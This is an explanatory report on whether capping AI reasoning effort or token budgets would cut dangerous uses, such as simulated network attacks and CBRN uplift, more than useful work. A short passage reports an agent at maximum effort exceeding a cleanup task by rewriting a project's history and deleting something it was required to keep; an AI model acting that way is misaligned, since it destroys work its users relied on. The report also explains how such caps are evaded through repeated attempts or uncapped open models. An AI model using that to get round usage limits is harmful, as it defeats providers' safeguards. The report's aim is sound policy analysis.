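Sun and colleagues also looked at the tasks each model solved at every effort level, where higher effort could add cost but no success. The models still spent more on these tasks at higher levels. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Sol's average cost for this group rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, and its average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. The researchers conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget from which a model uses only what each task needs.

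Part of the extra work at higher effort levels is checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest level and 12.3 at the highest. On easy tasks like these, a cap would mostly remove repeated checks and save money.

Turning reasoning off altogether had a less predictable effect. On tasks that Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low. Each call was shorter, but the total cost rose because the agent made many more calls and reread its growing history more often. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks both with reasoning off and at xhigh, compared with 57.3% at low. An agent can try something, read the result and try again, which seems to replace some of the missing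 reasoning.

On AIME, Terra solved 7.3% of problems with reasoning off, when it had to answer in one go, and 89.7% at low effort. So in mathematics, the first small amount of reasoning adds far more ability than any later increase, and a cap that still allows a modest amount preserves most of it.

### How much the result depends on the test

Some tests show much larger losses. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had agents measure how a material conducts and stores heat. The agents could run a few experiments of their own design and fit a simulator to the results, but on the hard tasks the simulator lacked some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. For each property, the agents had to give a range they were 95% sure contained the true value. The table shows how often the ranges did so on the hard tasks.

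| Model | Setting | Median output tokens per run | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 2,800 | 80% |
| | medium | 4,100 | 85% |
| | default | 20,800 | 99% |
| | max | 98,300 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | default (medium) | 3,500 | 62% |
| | high | 5,100 | 76% |
| | xhigh | 47,200 | 97% |
| | max | 75,700 | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | default | 3,300 | 94% |
| | max | 19,200 | 100% |

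Fable 5.2 and Astra are among the newest models with published scores by reasoning level. Reducing Fable 5.2 from its default to low cut its tokens by a factor of seven and its success rate by 19 points, for a k of about 22. Astra's k, between its default and max, is about 8, so k depends on the model as well as the test. Success rates also understate the loss here, because Weston and colleagues scored the ranges for precision too, and by that score Fable 5.2 was 12 times worse at low. Astra did well with few tokens because it designed gentler experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate.

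Some weaker models don't use extra reasoning well, so a cap reduces their ability less. The scores of Sonnet 4.5, Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 showed no detectable improvement at their highest settings, and Qwen3.8 used about 70,000 tokens per run by default but covered the truth only 38% of the time.

On *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a particle-physics test, Claude Opus 5.5's scores dropped sharply only at low effort. At that setting it used about a fifth of its usual tokens, and none of its three runs scored more than 11% of what an expert's analysis scored. The averages at medium, high and max effort were 36%, 49% and 38%. But the three runs at the default setting ranged from 8% to 89%, so the differences among those averages could easily be noise. On this task, cutting effort from max to medium would probably do little harm, while cutting it from medium to low could ruin the result.

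The same change in effort can help one model and hurt another. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a series of pictures from inside a physical apparatus and asked which controls somebody outside had operated at each of six steps. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 59.5% of the questions correctly at low effort and 74.0% at high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied with the apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on swinging pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in a transparent material. There were only ten questions for each apparatus, so these changes are uncertain.

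Business and programming tests give mixed results too. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data work, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every step up in effort, and going from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's Sol repaired 59.0% of faults at low effort, 65.9% at medium and 67.1% at high, but became slightly worse at locating them. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well models organise scattered information, found that high effort made no clear difference for GPT-5.6 Terra and used only 12% more tokens.

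In a few tests, the model scores the same at every effort level. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked Claude Opus 5 to build working versions of business accounting software and a drawing program. It got full marks on both tasks at all five effort levels, although the accounting task cost $1.00 at low and $4.79 at max. They warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter, because the tasks were too easy to show a difference. A provider that tested its cap on tasks like these would see no loss of ability, even if the cap reduced ability on harder tasks.

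### Why longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Ordinary arithmetic benchmarks didn't show the effect, so they built five main tasks designed to trigger it and added 15 safety-related ones. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Longer reasoning caused little decline on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, which suggests that longer reasoning and larger size lead to different errors.

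Later work suggests several reasons why more reasoning can reduce accuracy. A model may continue after it has found the answer and add a faulty step that changes it, which researchers call overthinking. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that maximum effort reduced accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. For tasks with images, Lin and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can bring in more details that the model doesn't interpret correctly.

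Long reasoning can also make a model run into other limits. All 65 runs in *Argo-Bench* that filled the model's context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high. In the heat experiments, 33 of Claude Opus 5.5's 198 runs at max reached a limit on the total text the agent could read and never submitted an answer. When Weston and colleagues doubled the limit, 22 of the 33 submitted an answer, and the gap between max and xhigh disappeared. Max had scored lower because the extra reasoning left too little room to finish, not because it made the model worse at physics.

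An agent at high effort may also do more than the task requires. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 was supposed to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it also rewrote the project's history and deleted something the test required it to keep, while its run at lower effort passed.

Training can change how reasoning length affects accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), models that answer questions about sound got worse or behaved erratically as their reasoning grew longer. Training that rewarded a better reasoning process made longer reasoning useful again, and adding a penalty for overthinking gave the best accuracy, 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The length at which further reasoning starts to reduce accuracy can therefore change with each new model.

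A slight cap can thus have the opposite of its intended effect. Lowering the maximum from the top setting to the next one down may make some models more accurate and cheaper to run, including for people with harmful aims.

### What an average user would lose

Many current models default to medium and most users don't choose the highest setting, so the loss from max to low overstates what they would notice. Among the five models that Sun and colleagues tested at both medium and low, the median loss from medium to low was about 10 points on AIME, 3 on GPQA, 3 on Terminal-Bench and none on SWE-Bench Pro. Inkling lost the most on GPQA, at 16 points, while Sol did slightly better at low. Everyday requests are probably easier than these benchmarks, so somebody who wants an email rewritten or a document summarised might notice only that the answers come faster.

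The loss would fall mainly on people with long or difficult work, such as the particle-physics analysis or the programming tasks in DeepSWE, and they may not be able to tell that the answers have got worse. When Claude Opus 5.5 missed the true value in the heat experiments at its default setting, its stated range was narrower than its error in 81% of cases, so the results looked more certain than they were. Sun and colleagues recommend that users start at the lowest level and move to the highest only when a reliable check shows that the first attempt failed. A cap would prevent that second attempt.

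## Do dangerous uses need more reasoning than routine ones?

A provider might accept those losses if a cap took much more away from people with dangerous aims. Selectivity measures the difference. It is the share of its success that a model keeps on useful tasks under a cap, minus the share that it keeps on dangerous tasks:

selectivity = U_cap / U_full − D_cap / D_full

U is the success rate on useful tasks and D is the success rate on dangerous ones, each measured with and without the cap. A score of 0 means the cap reduces both rates by the same proportion. A score of 1 means useful tasks succeed as often as before and dangerous tasks always fail. A negative score means the cap reduces success on useful tasks by a larger proportion.

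Most of the evidence on dangerous abilities by token budget comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds on 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Limiting that model to 2 million tokens per task would leave it with about 17% of its success rate at 50 million. If the same limit cut its success on useful tasks from 60% to 54% (an invented example), it would keep 90% of its success on those tasks, and the selectivity would be 0.73 (0.90 minus 0.17).

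The answer depends heavily on which tasks go into U and D. With AISI's results, the same limit can score anywhere from close to 1 to well below 0.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow and recorded when each success came. The main experiment covered six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and five benchmarks of ordinary work. Two of the benchmarks cover programming and computer tasks, and the others cover research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), specialist academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The researchers added AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a small system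 and retrieve hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

In the main experiment, each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and five times with only an acknowledgement of each submission. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary, so that a run could continue for millions of tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success as soon as one was correct. The scores therefore overstate how useful a run would be to someone who can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

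The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the largest one tested. The fifth column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, which makes it comparable to k in the logarithmic rule.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
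| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 | some |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 | some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 | none |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | | 50 million | | | 10 of 10 |
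| The Last Ones | | 100 million | | | 3 of 5 |

The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in reasoning at the end of the tested range, which is a low bar. The FrontierMath gain is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten were still improving at 50 million. A task limit could therefore restrict dangerous work, as represented by capture-the-flag tasks, with little effect on medical conversations. It would be less selective across useful work as a whole, because FrontierMath is also useful work and gained as much from a tenfold increase in tokens as any benchmark in the table.

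The paper and an AISI blog post on the same research report different software gains because they cover different token ranges. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's gains are 1.3 and 0.3 points, measured from the top of the usual range (7.3 million and 16 million tokens), by which point the models have made most of their gains.

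The 25% is also probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. The post gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, with Humanity's Last Exam stopping at 5 million tokens, but the paper's whole gain on that benchmark is 12 points, even starting from only 64,000 tokens. If the 25% is relative, a limit of 1 million tokens per task would leave the programming benchmarks about 80% of their success rate at 10 million (1 ÷ 1.25). Software work gains little from a larger budget only when the limit is already above several million tokens, so a provider that looked only at the paper's gains could underestimate the budget this work needs.

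AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support this, since the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it didn't. Somebody attacking a computer gets this kind of feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. Programmers get it from tests, and mathematicians can get it from software that verifies proofs.

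### A network attack that needs 30 million tokens

The Last Ones is the clearest case of a dangerous task that a reasoning limit would stop a model from completing. The model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next to steal data from a protected database. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours and now estimates about 20 hours.

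AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a smaller one that imitates an industrial control system. Success rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no plateau, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no technical skill to get this improvement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million.

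Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million. These simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

Cost does little to keep attackers to small token budgets. In the capture-the-flag tests, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

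Suppose a provider limits every task to 10 million tokens. The table works out selectivity for different choices of useful and dangerous tasks.

| Useful task | Share kept | Dangerous task | Share kept | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench conversations | about 100% | Finishing The Last Ones | 0% | 1.0 |
| HealthBench conversations | about 100% | Opus 4.6's average steps on The Last Ones | 61% | 0.39 |
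| HealthBench conversations | about 100% | Mythos Preview on the six longest capture-the-flag tasks | 100% | 0 |
| A software project that needs far more than 10 million tokens | 0% (assumed) | Opus 4.6's average steps on The Last Ones | 61% | −0.61 |

The third row comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. A limit of 10 million tokens would not stop either model on those five tasks.

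The last row has a real counterpart in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't on MirrorCode tasks that would take a human engineer weeks.

### All-or-nothing losses

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks in two agent evaluations and found that successful runs of any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The curve for the whole set is smooth because it combines many tasks with different thresholds, so its smoothness doesn't show that a cap makes the model a little worse at every task.

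Suppose one task usually takes 3 to 5 million tokens and another takes 20 to 40 million. A limit of 10 million would have little effect on the first but make the second nearly impossible. The average success rate would fall by about half, which doesn't describe the effect on either task. A provider worried about a particular attack therefore needs to know how many tokens that attack takes, which the average curve for hacking tasks doesn't show. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict from older models which tasks a new model will become able to do, so the provider would have to measure this on the model in question.

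About 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A 10-million-token limit would stop the model from solving these tasks. Testing can also easily miss that the model can solve them, because an evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens will conclude that it can't.

### Human working time and tokens

The number of tokens a task takes depends mainly on the task's length. AISI compared the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In both sets, tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions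 and a week's work takes billions. These estimates rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are only orders of magnitude.

A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, whether they involve building software or breaking into it. This is the main reason to doubt that a cap would affect dangerous uses much more than routine ones. If an attack and a legitimate project each take a skilled person 20 hours, they probably need similar numbers of tokens, so a limit that stops one will usually stop the other.

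There is still a case for the cap, because most people's requests are short. If a provider weighted useful tasks by how often people ask for them, U would barely change under a limit of several million tokens, while the models AISI tested could no longer complete a full network attack. Weighting tasks by their value to customers would give a lower U, because long agent runs do work that would otherwise take a professional days.

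It is unclear how much long, useful work gains from very large budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains had nearly stopped by 16 million tokens, and AISI notes that METR's results on software tasks suggest gains may not continue at high budgets. METR (2026) assumes that on most tasks today an agent's returns to extra spending fall off faster than a human's. *EdgeBench* (2026), which measures how agents improve as they work in an environment, fits a curve that levels off, and cites a programming contest in which agents reached a plateau while strong human competitors kept improving. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that their solutions kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although each tenfold increase eventually produced smaller gains.

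A cap would also hinder defensive security work, which involves the same search for flaws as an attack. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI for this.

A cap could even hurt defenders more, since they have to examine all of a large system and an intruder needs only one way in. But defenders can review each part of the program as a separate small job, while a complete intrusion takes many steps that each depend on the last. A limit of 10 million tokens per task might therefore allow most code review and still stop the kind of attack that The Last Ones simulates. None of these studies measured both attack and defense under the same limit.

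### Effort stayed high throughout

AISI's results apply to task limits and provide little evidence about effort settings or per-call limits. In the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort, or xhigh for Claude, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and varied only the limit for the whole task. The hacking data came from a very similar procedure.

The total also includes the text the model reads, which accounts for most of the tokens in a long run. Suppose an agent rereads a conversation averaging 60,000 tokens on every call and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. Each call uses 62,000 tokens, so a budget of 10 million lasts for about 160 calls, in which the model writes about 320,000 tokens. In such a run, cutting the total budget mostly reduces the number of steps the agent can take. A limit of 10 million total tokens is much tighter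 than a limit of 10 million reasoning tokens.

If a provider lowered the effort setting instead, the agent could take as many steps as before but would think less at each one. That might reduce success on The Last Ones a great deal or hardly at all. In the closest comparison, Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, low effort caused only a moderate loss. If hacking agents also made up for shorter thinking with more calls, as some of Sun and colleagues' agents did with reasoning off, an effort cap alone would do less than a task limit to stop a long attack, and it might be worse for people who ask single hard questions.

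The HealthBench plateau has the same weakness as evidence. Medical answers don't improve after the first 16,000 tokens when the model is running at high effort, but this doesn't show how good they would be with only 1,000 tokens. Low effort did reduce accuracy on the GPQA science questions, so an effort cap can still make short factual answers worse.

McFadyen and colleagues also suggest other reasons why HealthBench scores might look flat. The model may either have the relevant knowledge or lack it, and the smaller model that graded the answers may have been unable to detect improvements. The grader's errors on HealthBench were large, though they went about equally in both directions.

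### Short harmful answers

Scam emails, persuasive messages and dangerous pieces of information are all short. If a cap mainly prevents long tasks, a capped model could still produce most of them, since a model that can write a complaint to a landlord can also write a convincing message from a fake bank. This is an inference from task length, because none of AISI's seven benchmarks covers fraud or persuasion.

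Large-scale fraud may need thousands of separate conversations, but each is a small task that fits under any reasoning limit high enough for ordinary use. Account quotas would restrict such fraud more than a reasoning limit would.

HealthBench questions are roughly comparable to requests for dangerous knowledge, because both call for expert answers that can't be tested on the spot. If the comparison holds, a person asking for technical advice gets nearly the full benefit of the model within the first 16,000 tokens.

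### Biology and chemistry

Results by reasoning effort are hard to find for biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators have instead divided their findings by subject, stage of the work or type of user, which gives some idea of where a cap might matter.

Researchers measure the danger as uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the route to a biological weapon into stages and compares uplift across them. Uplift in gathering information is already large and has stopped growing from one model to the next. Uplift in modifying an organism is substantial and still growing. Uplift across the whole route is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily with newer models.

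A cap seems least effective at the information stage. If better models no longer add much there, a somewhat weakened one would probably help almost as much. A cap could have more effect on design work, such as proposing a new genetic sequence, because a model may have to compare many options and use specialised software, much like in the long agent tasks that token limits cut off. In that case, a task limit would remove the more advanced forms of help, which matter mainly to people with the skills to use them.

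*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that individuals acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting from AI, and that their lack of expertise and the physical laboratory work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment and turn information into practical ability. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more when they combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories. A cap on reasoning would probably leave lone actors with most of what they now get. It might take more from organised groups, but they are also better able to divide the work among several accounts or run an open model instead.

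Another test suggests that a model's help with planning can differ from its help with practical execution. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and separates uplift in making a plan from scratch from uplift in improving an existing one. In chemistry, the model it tested gave no measurable scientific uplift, but its help in revising the practical side of a plan came close to the level of concern. The model passed the threshold for expert-level interactive teaching in every subject, and experts gave that rating to between 19% and 69% of its conversations.

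Making a plan from scratch seems to need long reasoning in a way that teaching in conversation doesn't. If so, a cap would barely affect the teaching. A provider could check this fairly cheaply by running the same evaluation at low, medium and high effort, with expert graders who don't know which effort level produced each answer.

Better measurements of D may take time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviews existing experiments on harmful uplift, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and finds samples that are too small, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. It also warns that results on harmless tasks don't carry over easily to malicious ones, where users aim to exploit a system's weaknesses and the concern is what the most determined user can achieve. This is a reason to doubt that HealthBench is a good stand-in for dangerous biology.

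### What attackers can do without the capped model

The share of their success that dangerous users keep can understate a cap's effect. Suppose attackers succeed 35% of the time without the model, 50% with it and 40% with a capped version. They keep 80% of their success, but the model's contribution has fallen by two thirds, from 15 points to 5. When a model adds a little to what people could already do, a modest cap can remove much of what it adds.

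Attackers can also turn to models that nobody can cap, which limits how far a cap is worth tightening. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download. It performed about as well on 70 capture-the-flag tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Running 100 million tokens on the range costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

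GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averages 9.8 steps, so a limit of 10 million would already put it slightly below what an attacker could reach using GLM-5.2 without a limit. A tighter limit would restrict legitimate customers more and do little to stop attackers willing to switch models. A cap is more useful for a model far ahead of the open ones, such as Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps.

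### Newer models under the same limit

A token limit that stops one model from completing a dangerous task may not stop a newer one. With 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

AISI's time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, show the same trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon on its capture-the-flag tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend by a wide margin. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a news report in The Decoder on AISI's later work, gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the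 same limit for models released over the past year.

AISI estimates that the time horizon of current frontier models is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The 2-hour estimate is also hard to reconcile with models solving nearly all of those six tasks under the smaller limit, unless they fail some of the shorter ones. Human working time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model, and a provider couldn't rely on a limit of 2.5 million tokens to block every attack that takes an expert a day.

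Those two horizons give a rough idea of how fast a provider would have to tighten its limit. Cutting the tokens by a factor of 20 shortened the horizon by a factor of 7. If the horizon at a fixed limit doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, and the provider would have to cut tokens about fifteenfold to offset that. A limit of 10 million tokens would have to fall below 700,000 within a year. At a limit of 1 million, current models already lose about a fifth of their success on programming benchmarks, though later models would probably lose less.

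Newer models get further with the same tokens partly because they need fewer for each task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the output tokens that the oldest and newest models used on tasks that all the models could solve. On capture-the-flag hacking tasks, the fitted trend shows the newest model using about 40% as many tokens as the oldest, which came out a year earlier. Over ten months, the newest model's use fell to about 61% of the oldest's on Terminal-Bench and 78% on SWE-Bench Pro. Efficiency improved most in hacking, so an unchanged token limit would become less effective at restricting attacks faster than at restricting programming. But the comparison covers only 27 of the 71 hacking tasks, and they are the easy ones. Most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

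This doesn't loosen a limit while the model's weights stay the same, as they do just after an emergency, but it matters when the provider carries the limit over to a successor or updates the model under the same name. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version that finished it in six. Better software for running agents can also let a model do more with the same number of tokens.

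Newer models also lose more under a limit, because they make better use of large budgets. AISI found that horizons over the past year grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found plateaus in every period it examined, but also that the largest useful token budget grows over time. It found no consistent trend in the gain per token, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves grew clearly steeper only on hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. If both trends continue, an unchanged limit will allow longer attacks with each new model while cutting off a growing share of what that model could do for people with long, legitimate projects.

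## Can the lost ability be recovered by using a capped model more often?

A per-call cap doesn't limit the total computation used on a task, because the agent or its user can always make another call. McFadyen and colleagues set a limit of 30 million tokens for some programming runs. An agent that reread the longest possible conversation on every call could still make about 200 calls within that limit. At 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, it could use about 3 million reasoning tokens.

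Caparelli Piochi proposes in *The Inference Gap* that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. But that figure would be little help in judging what the model can do over the hundreds of calls in an agent's task.

A user can also start the whole task again, and this gets around a task limit as well.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a cap lowers a model's chance of completing a task from 50% to 10%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

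1 − (1 − p)^n

If a capped model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n = 10 attempts succeeds is about 65%. Seven attempts are enough to bring that chance back above 50%, and if the cap cut the tokens per attempt tenfold, they use fewer tokens than one uncapped attempt. At p = 0.01, it takes 69 attempts to reach 50%. If the cap reduces p to zero, more attempts don't help.

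The formula has two conditions. The attempts must be independent, and someone must be able to recognise a correct one.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found that repeated runs of one small model on the same problem were almost perfectly independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is an average over problems of different difficulty, this formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model solves half the tasks in a set 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 10%. The formula predicts that ten attempts at each task would solve about 65% of the set, but they would solve only about 45%.

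In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software development that includes building games, an agent made three fresh attempts at each game task. It solved 37.9% of these tasks on the first attempt, 58.6% within two and 62.1% within three, while the formula predicts about 76% within three. It solved 18 tasks at least once and ten of those on every attempt, so retries could help only on the other eight.

The shortfall grows with the number of attempts. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on its research-level mathematics problems. One run solved 29% and all 32 together solved 46%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each without success. Some of those ten may have been faulty, since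 Epoch estimated at the benchmark's release that about 7% of its problems contained errors.

These runs also show that repetition can easily make up for a mild cap. On Epoch's standard setup, GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high. In the repeated runs, a second attempt at medium added about 5 points, more than the 2 points gained by moving to high effort. Only someone who could tell which of the two answers was right would gain this much.

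A provider can't easily measure how much of the lost ability repeated attempts would recover. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem don't determine how often a model would succeed given more than n runs, however many problems the test contains, unless the tester makes assumptions about how difficulty varies. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing all five of its test runs, but a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per task in each condition. A capped model could look safe in a test of that size and still complete the task for a user who keeps trying.

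### Recognising a correct attempt

Getting at least one right answer from many attempts is much easier than identifying which answer is right. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and that share barely changed after about 64 attempts. When the answer a model gives most often is wrong, choosing the most common answer from more attempts only makes that wrong answer more certain to be selected.

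Programmers have a better method because they can run each program. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a 7-billion-weight model write eight programs for each task, ran the tests that a user could see on each one, and kept a program that passed. They then graded that program on hidden tests and compared it with one attempt by a 32-billion-weight model from the same family.

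| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

This compares two models, not one model with and without a cap, but it shows how much repetition can recover when a check is available. Repetition has limits even with a check. A 3-billion-parameter model given eight attempts reached only 19.8% on LiveCodeBench. When the models had to write their own tests, the tests sometimes failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

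McFadyen and colleagues' runs with and without feedback show how much checking answers helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers within a run added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, the gains were between 7 and 16 points with feedback and between 5 and 13 without, but McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded.

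The gains without feedback were measured generously, since any correct submission counted. Scoring only the first or the last submission lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep the right answer once they reached it.

### One long run or ten short ones

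McFadyen and colleagues tested whether breaking up the work loses anything by comparing one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one of them succeeded. The last column shows how long each short run had to be before ten of them began to beat one long run, which is a tenth of the total tokens used at that point.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Tokens per short run before ten beat one |
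|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 22,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 0.5 to 1 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.9 to 1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.3 to 3 million |

Parallel attempts help most on the first two benchmarks, which consist of self-contained questions. They help least when the model's environment changes as it works, as in a code repository, because each new run has to repeat the early steps.

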